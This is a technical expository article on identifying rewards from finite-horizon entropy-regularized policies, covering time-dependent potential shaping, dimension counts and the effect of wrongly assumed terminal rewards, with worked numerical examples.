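# Inferring rewards from finite-horizon soft-optimal policies: time-dependent potential shaping and terminal rewards

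## Soft-optimal choice over a fixed number of steps

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent acts to collect a large total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for good behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with introducing the inverse method in 2000. They also describe what they believe is its largest published real-world use, a model of Google Maps users' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the underlying question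 to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control policies reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost function.

The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Which ones do so depends on how the agent chooses and on how long it has. The agent considered here makes a fixed number of decisions and then stops. It favours actions with a higher value but gives every action some chance. The observer knows the environment and the agent's exact choice probabilities, and wants the reward. (In practice the observer would have to estimate those probabilities by counting. As Cao and colleagues point out, a deadline makes this more delicate, because one needs many short episodes instead of a single long one.)

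### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process with finite sets of states and actions, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. The agent makes T decisions, at times t = 0, ..., T-1, and T is called the horizon. At each of these times it collects a running reward f_t(s,a). After the last decision it reaches a state s_T and collects a terminal reward g(s_T). A discount factor γ ≤ 1 shrinks later rewards. A policy π_t(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state at each time.

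An agent that maximized only expected reward would have no reason to randomize, since some single action is always at least as good as any mixture. The model therefore adds a bonus for randomness. The agent maximizes

E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T-1} γ^t ( f_t(s_t,a_t) + λH(π_t(·|s_t)) ) + γ^T g(s_T) ],

where H(π) = -Σ_a π(a) log π(a) is the Shannon entropy, which is zero for a certain choice and log k for an even spread over k actions. The weight λ > 0 is the temperature. The policy that solves this problem is the soft-optimal policy, and one finds it by starting at the end and working back:

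V_T(s) = g(s)

Q_t(s,a) = f_t(s,a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s') | s,a]

V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ)

π_t(a|s) = exp((Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))/λ)

The soft value V_t(s) is the largest attainable sum of expected reward and entropy bonus from time t onward. Q_t(s,a) is the same quantity when the action at time t is fixed to be a. The last two lines come from an optimization that the agent solves in each state, choosing probabilities m(a) to maximize Σ_a m(a)Q_t(s,a) + λH(m). Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, gives log m(a) = Q_t(s,a)/λ plus a constant. The probabilities are therefore proportional to exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ), which is the softmax rule. Substituting them into the objective gives λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ), a smoothed maximum that exceeds the largest Q_t(s,a) by at most λ log k, where k is the number of actions. The agent settles on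 the best action as λ falls to zero and approaches a uniform choice as λ grows.

Taking logarithms in the last line gives the relation on which the inverse problem turns:

λ log π_t(a|s) = Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s).

The observer knows the left side, and the right side is the soft advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the soft value of the state. If the value of every action in a state rose by the same amount, the soft value would rise by that amount too, and the choice probabilities would not change. So the observer can learn from the policy exactly how much the values of actions differ within a state, but gets no direct information about the value of the state itself.

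### Why the policy changes as the end approaches

Suppose a worker has three decisions left. While untrained, she can work for a reward of 1 or train for a reward of 0, and training makes her trained from the next step on. Once trained, she can choose between two jobs that each pay 2. Let γ = λ = 1 and the terminal reward be zero. The running reward is the same at every step, but the recursion gives the untrained worker a different policy at each one.

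| Time | Q_t(work) | Q_t(train) | Probability of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 (last decision) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| t = 1 | 2.31 | 2.69 | 0.59 |
| t = 0 | 4.21 | 5.39 | 0.76 |

At her last decision, training costs the worker a unit of pay, and she has no steps left to earn it back. She still trains about a quarter of the time, because the entropy bonus keeps every probability above zero. If she trains one step earlier, she gets the return on training once, and if she trains two steps earlier, she gets it twice. Each Q_t includes V_{t+1}, the value of the future, which changes with t. The terminal reward also affects her choices through this value. If ending up trained carried a terminal reward of 1, she would be indifferent at her last decision and would train with probability one half.

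On an infinite horizon, this time dependence disappears. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the value of a state cannot depend on the time because infinitely many steps always remain. The soft value V then solves a single equation with V on both sides, and the policy is the same at every step. If γ is below 1, the finite-horizon solution also approaches the infinite-horizon one far from the deadline, because each step backward multiplies the largest gap between their soft values by at most γ.

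A soft-optimal policy can be the same at every step even when the horizon is finite. This happens when the terminal reward equals the infinite-horizon soft value, because the recursion then returns the same function at every step and the agent follows the infinite-horizon policy. It also happens when actions do not affect the next state and the running reward does not change with time.

### Where the model comes from

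There are two quite different arguments for the entropy bonus. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, start from an observer rather than from an agent who likes randomness. The observer has recorded average features of someone's behaviour, such as the time spent on each type of road, and wants to predict that person's actions without assuming more than the record supports. Many policies reproduce the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest causal entropy, which is the sum over time of the entropy of each action given what the agent knows at that moment. The solution is the backward recursion above, with λ = 1 and a running reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The weights are the multipliers on the constraints, so the method produces a reward function without assuming one at the start.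 They also proved that this choice minimizes the predictor's worst-case logarithmic loss over distributions consistent with the averages.

The word "causal" matters when the environment is random. An earlier version of the maximum-entropy method gave each whole trajectory a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 half the time and -100 the other half. The trajectory formula in effect lets the agent choose the lucky outcome with log 2 subtracted from its reward, so the formula can predict that the agent gambles even though a safe path has a higher expected return. Causal entropy avoids this error by conditioning each action only on the past and present.

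The causal-entropy model was attractive partly because it allows for the mistakes that real demonstrators make. If a model assumes perfect optimization, there may be no reward that fits their behavior. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a cost function to five imperfect attempts to hover a simulated helicopter, each 100 time steps long. An inverse method that assumed exact optimality did badly because no cost function made the recorded features optimal. The causal-entropy model matches the demonstrator's expected performance by construction.

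Economists had derived the same formulas in a different way. In the model that Rust published in 1987, which Rawat and Rust retell, a person in state s who takes action a receives f(s,a) plus a private shock ε(a). The person sees all the shocks before choosing the best action, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see the shocks. If the shocks are independent across actions and dates and follow the type I extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, the probability that action a is best is exactly the softmax formula, and the expected value of the best action is the log-sum.

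Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves the equivalence on an infinite horizon. The shocks must have mean zero and scale equal to the temperature, although a different mean only adds the same constant to all the values and does not change the policy. The argument treats one decision at a time, so it also holds for a fixed number of steps. A person who picks an unlikely action must have drawn a large shock in its favour, and the expected shock of the chosen action is -λ log π(a|s). Averaged over actions, this is λ times the entropy, so the entropy bonus represents the average shock of the chosen action in the economists' version.

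The two accounts differ in the motives they attribute to people. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy, and prefer the view that people maximize rewards that outsiders see only in part. Kang notes that records of states and actions cannot show which account is right, because both models assign the same probability to every such record. The choice of account therefore makes no difference to the inverse problem, and results from the two literatures are interchangeable. Both literatures include finite horizons. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) analyses a finite-horizon model with extreme-value shocks and lists a finite horizon among the reasons a decision rule may change between periods.

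### Rewards that produce the same policy

Since a policy reveals only comparisons within a state, one can look for changes to the reward that raise the value of all actions in a state equally. Potential shaping is such a change. Take any function h of the state, and replace the reward f(s,a) by

f(s,a) + h(s) - γE[h(s') | s,a].

Shaping adds h(s) to the reward in the current state s and subtracts the discounted h of the next state. On an infinite horizon, this raises both the soft value of s and Q(s,a) for every action a by h(s). The soft advantage and the policy therefore do not change. Because h is the same at every time step, it is a static potential.

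Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in 1999 for agents that maximize reward exactly. They wrote it with the opposite sign, adding γφ(s') - φ(s), so their potential φ is -h. Gleave and Toyer restate the theorem and extend it to soft-optimal policies. Shaping leaves both optimal and soft-optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities are. The version for optimal policies also allows the reward to be multiplied by any positive number, but the soft-optimal version does not, because doubling all rewards at a fixed temperature makes the agent more decisive.

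For soft-optimal agents shaping is also the only ambiguity, and this is where the entropy bonus helps the observer. If an agent always takes the best action, one can lower the reward of an action it never takes without affecting anything it does, and no potential need account for the change. A soft-optimal agent takes every action sometimes, and any such change would show up in its probabilities. Cao and colleagues turned this into an exact description of the infinite-horizon case. Their Theorem 1 covers any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any discount factor below 1. For every function v of the state there is exactly one reward that makes π soft-optimal and has v as its soft value:

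f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) - γE[v(s') | s,a].

The policy thus fixes the reward up to one free function of the state. Any two rewards that fit the policy differ by a shaping term whose static potential is the difference of their soft values. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k-1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free values, one per state. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for continuous state spaces and note that a policy still doesn't determine a unique reward, even though entropy makes the policy for a given reward unique.

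Very different rewards can produce the same policy. Setting v to zero gives f = λ log π, which rewards each action according to how likely the agent is to take it. Under this reward the agent has nothing to gain from the future, yet the reward exactly reproduces the behaviour of a far-sighted planner. Rawat and Rust use this example to warn that two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour when the transition probabilities change.

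All of this assumes that the agent never stops. The shaping terms cancel between consecutive steps, so their discounted sum after T steps is h(s_0) - γ^T h(s_T). The agent doesn't control its starting state, so the first term cannot affect its choices. The second term goes to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1. If the agent stops after a fixed number of steps, the second term remains, and it can affect the agent's choices because the agent influences its final state.

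In the worker's case, h is 1 for the trained state and 0 for the untrained one, and the terminal reward stays at zero. The reward for training falls from 0 to -1, while the other running rewards stay the same. The probability that she trains at her last decision falls from 0.27 to 0.12, so a change that would not affect the policy on an infinite horizon affects it here. The observer of a finite-horizon agent also has more information, because there is a separate policy for each of the T decisions. But the running reward may change from step to step, and the terminal reward is also unknown. A deadline could therefore narrow or widen the set of rewards that fit the observed policies.

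## Recovering the reward by working backward from the last step

At her last decision, the untrained worker trains with probability 0.27, so the log odds are 1 in favour of working. She has no later decisions to consider, so an observer who knows that the terminal reward is zero can conclude that work pays 1 more than training at that step. One decision earlier, she trains with probability 0.59, and the log odds are 0.38 in favour of training. This figure is the sum of the immediate reward difference between training and work, -1, and the later gain from being trained, 1.38. The observer can infer only the sum from her choices. She would make the same choices at both decisions if training paid 0.38 more than work at the earlier one and the trained jobs paid only 0.62 each at the last one, since training would then bring her no future gain.

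Repeating this for each of the T decisions, from last to first, gives every reward that fits the policy. We assume for now that the observer knows the terminal reward g and that the running reward may change from step to step.

### A reward for every guess about the future

A soft-optimal agent satisfies λ log π_t(a|s) = Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s). Writing out Q_t and moving terms across gives

f_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + V_t(s) - γE[V_{t+1}(s') | s,a].

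The observer knows the first term on the right, and also knows V_T, which equals g. The observer does not know V_0, ..., V_{T-1}, but as Cao and colleagues point out, any guess will do. Choose any functions v_0, ..., v_{T-1} of the state, put v_T = g, and define

f_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) - γE[v_{t+1}(s') | s,a].

Under this running reward the policy π is soft-optimal, and its soft value is v.

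The proof starts at the end, where V_T = g = v_T. Suppose that V_{t+1} = v_{t+1} at some later step. The expected future then cancels in

Q_t(s,a) = f_t(s,a) + γE[v_{t+1}(s') | s,a] = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s),

and the log-sum becomes

V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp(v_t(s)/λ) = v_t(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. The agent chooses a with probability exp((Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))/λ), which is π_t(a|s), and the argument moves on to t-1. For a given v there is also no other running reward that works, since the first formula above holds for every soft-optimal agent and fixes f_t once the soft values are in place.

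This method does not depend on the size of γ. On an infinite horizon, Cao and colleagues need γ below 1 because there is no last step to start from, so they must show that v is the only solution to the equation for the soft value V. Jensen's inequality shows that the smallest value of V - v across states is at least γ times itself, so with γ below 1 it cannot be negative. A matching argument shows that the largest value cannot be positive. With γ = 1, both inequalities are always true and rule out no other solutions. A finite horizon avoids this difficulty, so *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) states the formula for every discount factor from 0 to 1 inclusive, with a temperature of 1 and a terminal reward of zero.

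The formula works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability. If the reward can change freely at each step, observing such a policy can therefore never show that the agent is not soft-optimal. Even a person who picked actions by rolling a different loaded die at each step would be soft-optimal for some reward. The model becomes testable only with a further restriction, such as requiring the reward to stay the same over time.

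The policy does settle some things at the last step. For two actions a and b in the same state, v_{T-1}(s) cancels, leaving

f_{T-1}(s,a) - f_{T-1}(s,b) = λ log(π_{T-1}(a|s)/π_{T-1}(b|s)) - γ(E[g(s') | s,a] - E[g(s') | s,b]).

Everything on the right is known. At an earlier step, the same subtraction leaves γ times the difference between the two actions' expected v_{t+1}, and the observer can choose v_{t+1} freely. This difference is zero for every choice of v_{t+1} only if both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities.

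### When two rewards give the same policy

Take two running rewards f and f' with the same terminal reward g. They produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when there is a time-indexed potential h with h_T = 0 and

f'_t(s,a) - f_t(s,a) = h_t(s) - γE[h_{t+1}(s') | s,a] for every t, s and a.

Working backward again shows that such a difference does not change the policy. At time T both soft values equal g and h_T is zero, so V'_T = V_T + h_T. If V'_{t+1} = V_{t+1} + h_{t+1}, then the extra γE[h_{t+1}] in the expected future value cancels the one that the new reward subtracts, so Q'_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + h_t(s). Since h_t(s) is the same for every action in state s, the soft value also shifts by h_t(s) and the policy stays the same.

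Conversely, suppose the two rewards give the same policy. Subtracting their inversion formulas cancels the λ log π_t(a|s) terms and leaves the shaping formula, with the difference between the two soft values, h_t = V'_t - V_t, as the potential. Both soft values equal g at step T, so h_T = g - g = 0.

This lets us compare two candidate rewards without solving for either policy. We start with the difference u_t = f'_t - f_t at the last step. If u_{T-1}(s,a) depends on the action in any state, the policies differ. Otherwise its value is h_{T-1}(s). We then compute u_{T-2}(s,a) + γE[h_{T-1}(s') | s,a], which must also be the same for every action. Its value is h_{T-2}(s). If the test succeeds at every step back to t = 0, the two rewards belong to the same equivalence class.

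If an agent receives only the shaping term h_t(s) - γE[h_{t+1}(s') | s,a] at each step, with no entropy bonus, its expected return from state s at time t is h_t(s) under every policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (with γ = 1) that the shaping terms are the only rewards for which all actions are always equally good, whatever policy the agent follows.

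The condition h_T = 0 also fixes the failed shaping of the worker's reward. The static potential subtracted 1 from her reward for training, even at the last decision, when no later step could add it back. If the potential drops to zero after the last decision, training there gives a reward of 0, as it did originally, and the trained jobs give 3 instead of 2. Training still gives -1 at the two earlier decisions, but the extra 1 at the end offsets this, so she makes the same choices as under the original reward.

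### How many numbers remain free

With a separate reward at each step, the running reward has T|S||A| entries, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The policy gives |A| - 1 independent numbers for each time and state, or T|S|(|A| - 1) in all. The difference, T|S|, is the number of values v_t(s) with t < T that the observer may choose.

Different choices of v give different rewards, so the set of rewards has exactly this dimension. This follows from Shehab and colleagues' linear system, whose T|S||A| equations relate the rewards and the soft values to the logarithms of the policy. Each equation at time t involves only v_t and v_{t+1}, and the equations for the last step involve only v_{T-1}, because the terminal value is set to zero. If two choices of v gave the same reward, they would have to agree at the last step, then at the one before it, and so on back to the first.

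On an infinite horizon, the same count left |S| free values. A finite horizon of T steps multiplies this by T, and Shehab and colleagues describe rewards that vary over time as making the problem even more ill-posed, since ambiguity can enter at every step. But the number of facts about the reward that can be read from the policy also grows by a factor of T, so the free values are still 1/|A| of the reward's entries, or half with two actions and a tenth with ten. This holds when the reward may change at every step and the terminal reward is known.

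The count assumes that the observer knows the policy at every time and in every state. An observer who watches the agent sees its choices only at reachable pairs of time and state. If the agent always starts in the same state, for instance, the observer never sees what it would do in any other state at t = 0. Let N be the number of reachable pairs before time T. Each reachable pair has one free value. At an unreachable pair, all |A| reward entries are free, because no soft value at a reachable pair depends on them. The total is N + (T|S| - N)|A|, which is larger than T|S| whenever some pair is unreachable and the agent has more than one action.

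The reachable pairs depend only on the starting states and the transition probabilities, not on the reward, because a soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability. If the agent always took its best action, the reachable pairs would also depend on the reward, and the observer would have to know part of the reward to identify them.

### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, one that always leads to A and one that always leads to B. The agent makes two decisions, with λ = γ = 1 and a terminal reward of zero, and earns 1 for each step it begins in B. At t = 1, both actions have the same value in each state because the terminal reward is zero, so the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. The soft values are V_1(A) = log 2 = 0.693 and V_1(B) = 1 + log 2 = 1.693. At t = 0, moving to B is therefore worth 1 more than moving to A,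 so the agent moves to B with probability e/(1+e) = 0.731 from either state.

An observer who sets v_0 = v_1 = 0 gets the reward log π_t(a|s). Setting v_1 = 0.693 and v_0 = 2.006 in both states gives a reward that is easier to interpret. The table compares these two rewards with the original.

| Time and move | Probability | 1 for each step begun in B | v = 0 | 1 for moving to B at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
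| t = 0, A to A | 0.269 | 0 | -1.313 | 0 |
| t = 0, A to B | 0.731 | 0 | -0.313 | 1 |
| t = 0, B to A | 0.269 | 1 | -1.313 | 0 |
| t = 0, B to B | 0.731 | 1 | -0.313 | 1 |
| t = 1, from A, either move | 0.500 | 0 | -0.693 | 0 |
| t = 1, from B, either move | 0.500 | 1 | -0.693 | 0 |

All three rewards give the same policy. Under the first, the agent earns reward for being in B, while under the last it earns 1 only for going there on the first step. The potential that relates these two rewards has h_0 and h_1 equal to -1 in B and 0 in A, and h_2 equal to 0 in both. For the reward with v = 0, the potential is minus the original soft value, so h_0 is -2.006 in A and -3.006 in B.

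Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the reward with v = 0 myopic. When the terminal reward is zero, every equivalence class contains exactly one myopic reward, so it can serve as the class's label. But it is a poor guide to the agent's goal. In the example, all its entries are negative, and starting a step in B gives no higher reward than starting it in A.

Shehab and colleagues use a different pair of readings to illustrate why the inverse problem is ambiguous. An agent that moves from location A to location B may like B, or it may dislike A. In the two-state example, disliking A would mean a reward of -1 for each step begun in A and 0 for each step begun in B. This is the original reward minus 1 everywhere, and it gives the same policy. Even a constant change to the reward requires a potential that varies with time, which here is minus the number of decisions left (h_0 = -2, h_1 = -1 and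 h_2 = 0).

The running reward in this example has eight entries, but the table has only six rows because the two moves at t = 1 always have equal rewards. The policy supplies four independent probabilities, which leaves four free values. If the agent always starts in A, the observer never sees a choice in B at t = 0. The three reachable pairs then have one free value each, and the rewards for the two moves from B at t = 0 are entirely free, so the total is five.

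### What the shaping terms add up to

Changing the reward by a potential moves payments from one step to another. Along a trajectory s_0, a_0, s_1, ..., s_T, the discounted shaping terms sum to

Σ_{t=0}^{T-1} γ^t (h_t(s_t) - γE[h_{t+1}(s') | s_t,a_t]) = h_0(s_0) - γ^T h_T(s_T) + Σ_{t=0}^{T-1} γ^{t+1} (h_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - E[h_{t+1}(s') | s_t,a_t]).

If transitions are deterministic, the last sum is zero. With h_T = 0 as well, only h_0(s_0) is left. In the two-state example, an agent that goes from A to B earns a total of 1 under the original reward and -1.006 under the myopic one. An agent that stays in A for the first step earns 0 and -2.006, respectively. The difference is 2.006 in both cases and 3.006 for every path that starts in B.

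In a deterministic environment, an observer can therefore compare the total rewards of any two paths from the same start. With γ = 1, the probability that the agent takes a given path is exp((R - V_0(s_0))/λ), where R is the path's total reward, including the terminal one. For example, the path from A to B and back to A has probability 0.731 × 0.5 = 0.366, which matches exp(1 - 2.006). The observer still cannot determine the constant added to the total rewards from each starting state, or the timing of the rewards along a path.

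The last sum in the identity comes from random transitions. Each term is the difference between the potential of the state the agent reached and the average potential of the states it might have reached. Suppose an attempt to move from A to B at t = 0 succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A, and let h_1(B) = 1 and every other potential be zero. Shaping subtracts 0.8 from the agent's reward for the attempt. If the agent reaches B, shaping adds 1 at the next step, for a net change of 0.2. If it stays in A, the net change is -0.8. The average over the two outcomes is 0.8 × 0.2 - 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

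These remainders average to zero under every policy, so they don't affect the agent's choices. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues find a similar term in their version of shaping, where the potential also depends on the action. They describe the term as extra encouragement for transitions that turn out better than expected, and it also averages to zero.

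The remainders matter when data is limited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two ways of fitting a reward to recorded trajectories. The first maximizes the likelihood of the recorded actions, and the second minimizes the gap between the best attainable objective and the total reward of the recorded trajectories. With unlimited data, the remainders average out and the two methods agree. With finite data, they agree only if transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, the second method remains a convex problem but the first can be nonconvex, so it is unclear whether the maximum-likelihood reward can always be computed efficiently.

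### Putting the clock into the state

Including time in the state turns a time-indexed potential into a static one. Let x = (t,s), so that each action takes the agent from (t,s) to some (t+1,s'). Then the running reward f_t(s,a) becomes a fixed function of x and a, and h_t(s) becomes a fixed function of x. On this larger state space, the finite-horizon result is ordinary potential shaping with the potential set to zero at every pair (T,s).

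This also explains the dimension count, because the infinite-horizon theorem left one free value per state, and the agent still has a decision to make at T|S| time-state pairs. Setting γ = 1 causes no trouble because the agent can never return to an earlier x and every path ends after T steps.

Adding time to the state works because time advances the same way whatever the agent does or learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) considers potentials that depend on other quantities. If the potential depends on a belief or visit count that evolves as a Markov chain, one can add that quantity to the state in the same way. If it depends on the learner's own value estimates or stored experience, the state would have to include those too, and a guarantee for this much larger process would not imply that the best policy in the original environment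 stays the same.

### Where time-dependent potentials come from

Researchers first used shaping to teach agents. Harutyunyan and colleagues recount a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent learning to ride a bicycle extra reward for progress towards its goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward forever. Ng and co-authors' potentials removed the benefit of looping. Their proof required a potential that never changed, but several later methods adjusted the potential while the agent was learning. Some researchers thought the potential had to converge before the agent's policy could.

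Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. They add

γΦ(s',t') - Φ(s,t)

to the reward, where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' the time at which it arrives in s'. Each arrival term cancels the departure term of the next step, provided both use the potential as it stood at that moment. The discounted return then changes by -Φ(s_0,t_0) and every action's value in state s changes by -Φ(s,t). With Φ = -h, this is the same shift in Q_t as above. They demonstrated the guarantee on agents whose potentials changed at random and never settled.

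The proof applies to agents that choose by comparing action values, and Devlin and Kudenko list the softmax rule as one example. Time in the proof runs through all of training, while t here counts decisions within one episode. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem covers a potential revised once per step, so the two measures of time coincide.

Devlin and Kudenko sum over an infinite sequence of steps, so no end term appears. They also write that Ng and co-authors' guarantee covers finite horizons, but the worker's case shows that the guarantee then needs a condition on the final potential. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) makes the same point about learning algorithms that cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. Bahrpeyma's restatement of the dynamic theorem includes the missing condition that the potential at the end of an episode must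 not depend on what the agent did. This potential is usually set to zero, but any other constant also works because it adds the same amount to every path.

A static potential affects a learner in the same way as changing its initial value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no choice of initial estimates can reproduce a changing potential, because the estimates are set before the changes occur. This difference between static and dynamic shaping arises during learning, so it doesn't matter to an observer who has the finished policy.

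*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves the static result for agents whose bonus rewards staying close to a reference policy π^0 rather than spreading choices evenly. On a finite horizon, the same change replaces λ log π_t(a|s) with λ log(π_t(a|s)/π^0(a|s)) in the inversion formula and leaves the shaping terms unchanged.

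### General state and action spaces

So far, the sets of states and actions have been finite. In an appendix on identifiability, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the equivalence to very general spaces, including continuous ones, where a state might be the position of a robot arm and an action the force on its joints. They set γ = 1, use no terminal reward, and let the transition probabilities change over time. Integrals replace the sums over actions, and probability densities replace the probabilities. Rewards and potentials must be bounded.

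Unreachable pairs need more care when states are continuous, because the agent typically has probability zero of hitting any particular state. Changing the reward at a single point then does not affect anything the observer might see. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore prove two versions of the result. Two rewards give the same choice densities in every state at every time exactly when they differ by a shaping term whose potential ends at zero. They give the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by such a term plus changes that the agent has probability zero of encountering. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the same sets of trajectories have probability zero for all soft-optimal agents in a given environment, so the changes allowed in the second version do not depend on the reward either.

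The same appendix covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The observer can then recover the weights up to combinations of features that amount to a shaping term, apart from events of probability zero. These combinations don't depend on the true weights. In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that the agent earns θ for each step that begins in B and nothing otherwise. No nonzero multiple of this feature is a shaping term, because a reward for being in B at t = 1 makes the choice at t = 0 matter. The observer can therefore compute θ = log(0.731/0.269) = 1. If the agent might also earn a constant amount at every step, the observer still gets θ = 1 but learns nothing about the constant, because a constant reward is itself a shaping term.

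## Terminal rewards that are known, unknown or wrongly assumed

An observer who works backward from the last step must start with a terminal reward g. So far the observer has known g, which forced the potential to end at zero. In practice, the observer may not know g, or may assume without checking that it is zero.

### The terminal reward as a boundary condition

The backward argument also applies to two pairs of running and terminal rewards, (f,g) and (f',g'), except that the soft values at time T are now g and g'. The two pairs therefore give the same soft-optimal policy exactly when f' and f differ by the shaping terms of a time-indexed potential whose terminal value h_T is g' - g instead of zero.

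Now h_T is free as well as h_0, ..., h_{T-1}, so the pairs have (T+1)|S| free dimensions. Subtracting constraints from unknowns gives the same number, because g adds |S| unknowns and the policy adds no new constraints.

The running reward alone has fewer free dimensions, because some potentials change g but not f. These are the potentials with h_t(s) = γE[h_{t+1}(s') | s,a] for every action at every step. One example is adding a constant c to the terminal reward, with h_t = γ^{T-t}c. In general, these potentials correspond to changes in g whose expected value the agent cannot influence from any state at any time. If actions never affect the next state, every change to g can be made without changing f, so not knowing g adds no uncertainty about f. If constants are the only such changes, the class for f has (T+1)|S| - 1 dimensions, which is |S| - 1 more than when the observer knows g.

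In the example with states A and B and two decisions, the pairs have six free dimensions. The agent can always choose where it ends up, so adding a constant to g is the only change to g alone that preserves the policy. This removes one dimension, so the class for f has five, compared with four when the observer knew that g was zero. With ten states and twenty decisions, the class for f has 200 dimensions if g is known to be zero and at most 209 if g is unknown.

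The increase is small because the last running reward can absorb any terminal reward. If we replace f_{T-1}(s,a) with f_{T-1}(s,a) + γE[g(s') | s,a] and set g to zero, Q_{T-1} stays the same, and so does the policy at every step. For example, an agent with a bonus for ending in B behaves like an agent that collects the discounted bonus when it makes its last move to B. An observer who assumes the wrong g can therefore still find a running reward that is correct at every step except the last. Knowing g does not constrain the other potentials.

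Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, reached a similar conclusion about economic models of choice. Some applied researchers had assumed a final date at which they knew the value of certain actions. Magnac and Thesmar found that this assumption does little to determine payoffs, because the observer also needs an assumption about one action's payoff in every earlier period.

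Knowing g matters more when the observer also restricts f, for example by requiring the running reward to be the same at every step. Under this restriction, an observer who knows g in the A/B example can determine f up to an added constant, while one who does not know g is left with two free dimensions. More generally, wherever a known g would leave only a constant undetermined, an unknown g leaves |S| free dimensions.

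### Assuming the wrong terminal reward

Suppose the agent has a time-homogeneous running reward f and a terminal reward g, but the observer believes that the terminal reward is zero. The observer's pair must then differ from the true one by a potential with h_T = 0 - g = -g. Using the same function at every earlier step, h_t = -g, gives

f̃(s,a) = f(s,a) - g(s) + γE[g(s') | s,a].

This reward is also time-homogeneous, and with a terminal reward of zero it produces exactly the agent's policy, so the fit gives the observer no sign that anything is wrong.

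In the A/B example, let f = 0, g(A) = 0 and g(B) = 1, with two decisions and λ = γ = 1, so only the final state is rewarded. At t = 1 the agent moves to B with probability e/(1+e) = 0.731 from either state. At t = 0 it is indifferent between A and B, because it can reach B from either state on the last move. The table shows what the observer infers from this behavior.

| Move | Probability at t = 0 | Probability at t = 1 | True running reward | Inferred running reward |
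|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0 | 1 |
| B to A | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0 | -1 |
| B to B | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |

The observer interprets the agent's preference for ending in B as a reward of 1 for entering B and a penalty of 1 for leaving it. Under this inferred reward, the agent is indifferent at t = 0 for a different reason. If it enters B early, it receives 1 immediately but can't receive it at the next step, and it would incur the penalty if it left.

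Apart from an added constant, this is the only time-homogeneous reward that fits with g = 0. Any other reward that fits must differ from it at t = 1 by a function h_1(s) of the state alone. A difference between h_1(A) and h_1(B) would change how attractive it is to move to B at t = 0, so the two must be equal and h_1 must be constant.

Watching the agent under other deadlines would not expose the mistake. With three decisions, both the true and the inferred reward give probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.731 for moving to B. With no deadline and γ below 1, the inferred reward is a pure shaping term, so the agent would be indifferent at every step, as it would be with no reward at all. Removing the prize for ending in B would expose the mistake, because the agent would become indifferent at its last decision too, while an observer who thought there was no prize would expect no change.

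Assuming the wrong terminal reward can distort an account of someone's motives, as the untrained worker's case shows. Suppose that being trained after her last decision is worth 1 to her, perhaps because it raises her pension. An observer who assumes a terminal reward of zero infers that training pays 1, the same as work, when it pays nothing. The trained jobs still appear to pay 2. The observer would conclude that she is paid to train or enjoys it, and would miss the pension. If γ were 0.9, the trained jobs would appear to pay 1.9, because the pension's value would shrink with each step of delay.

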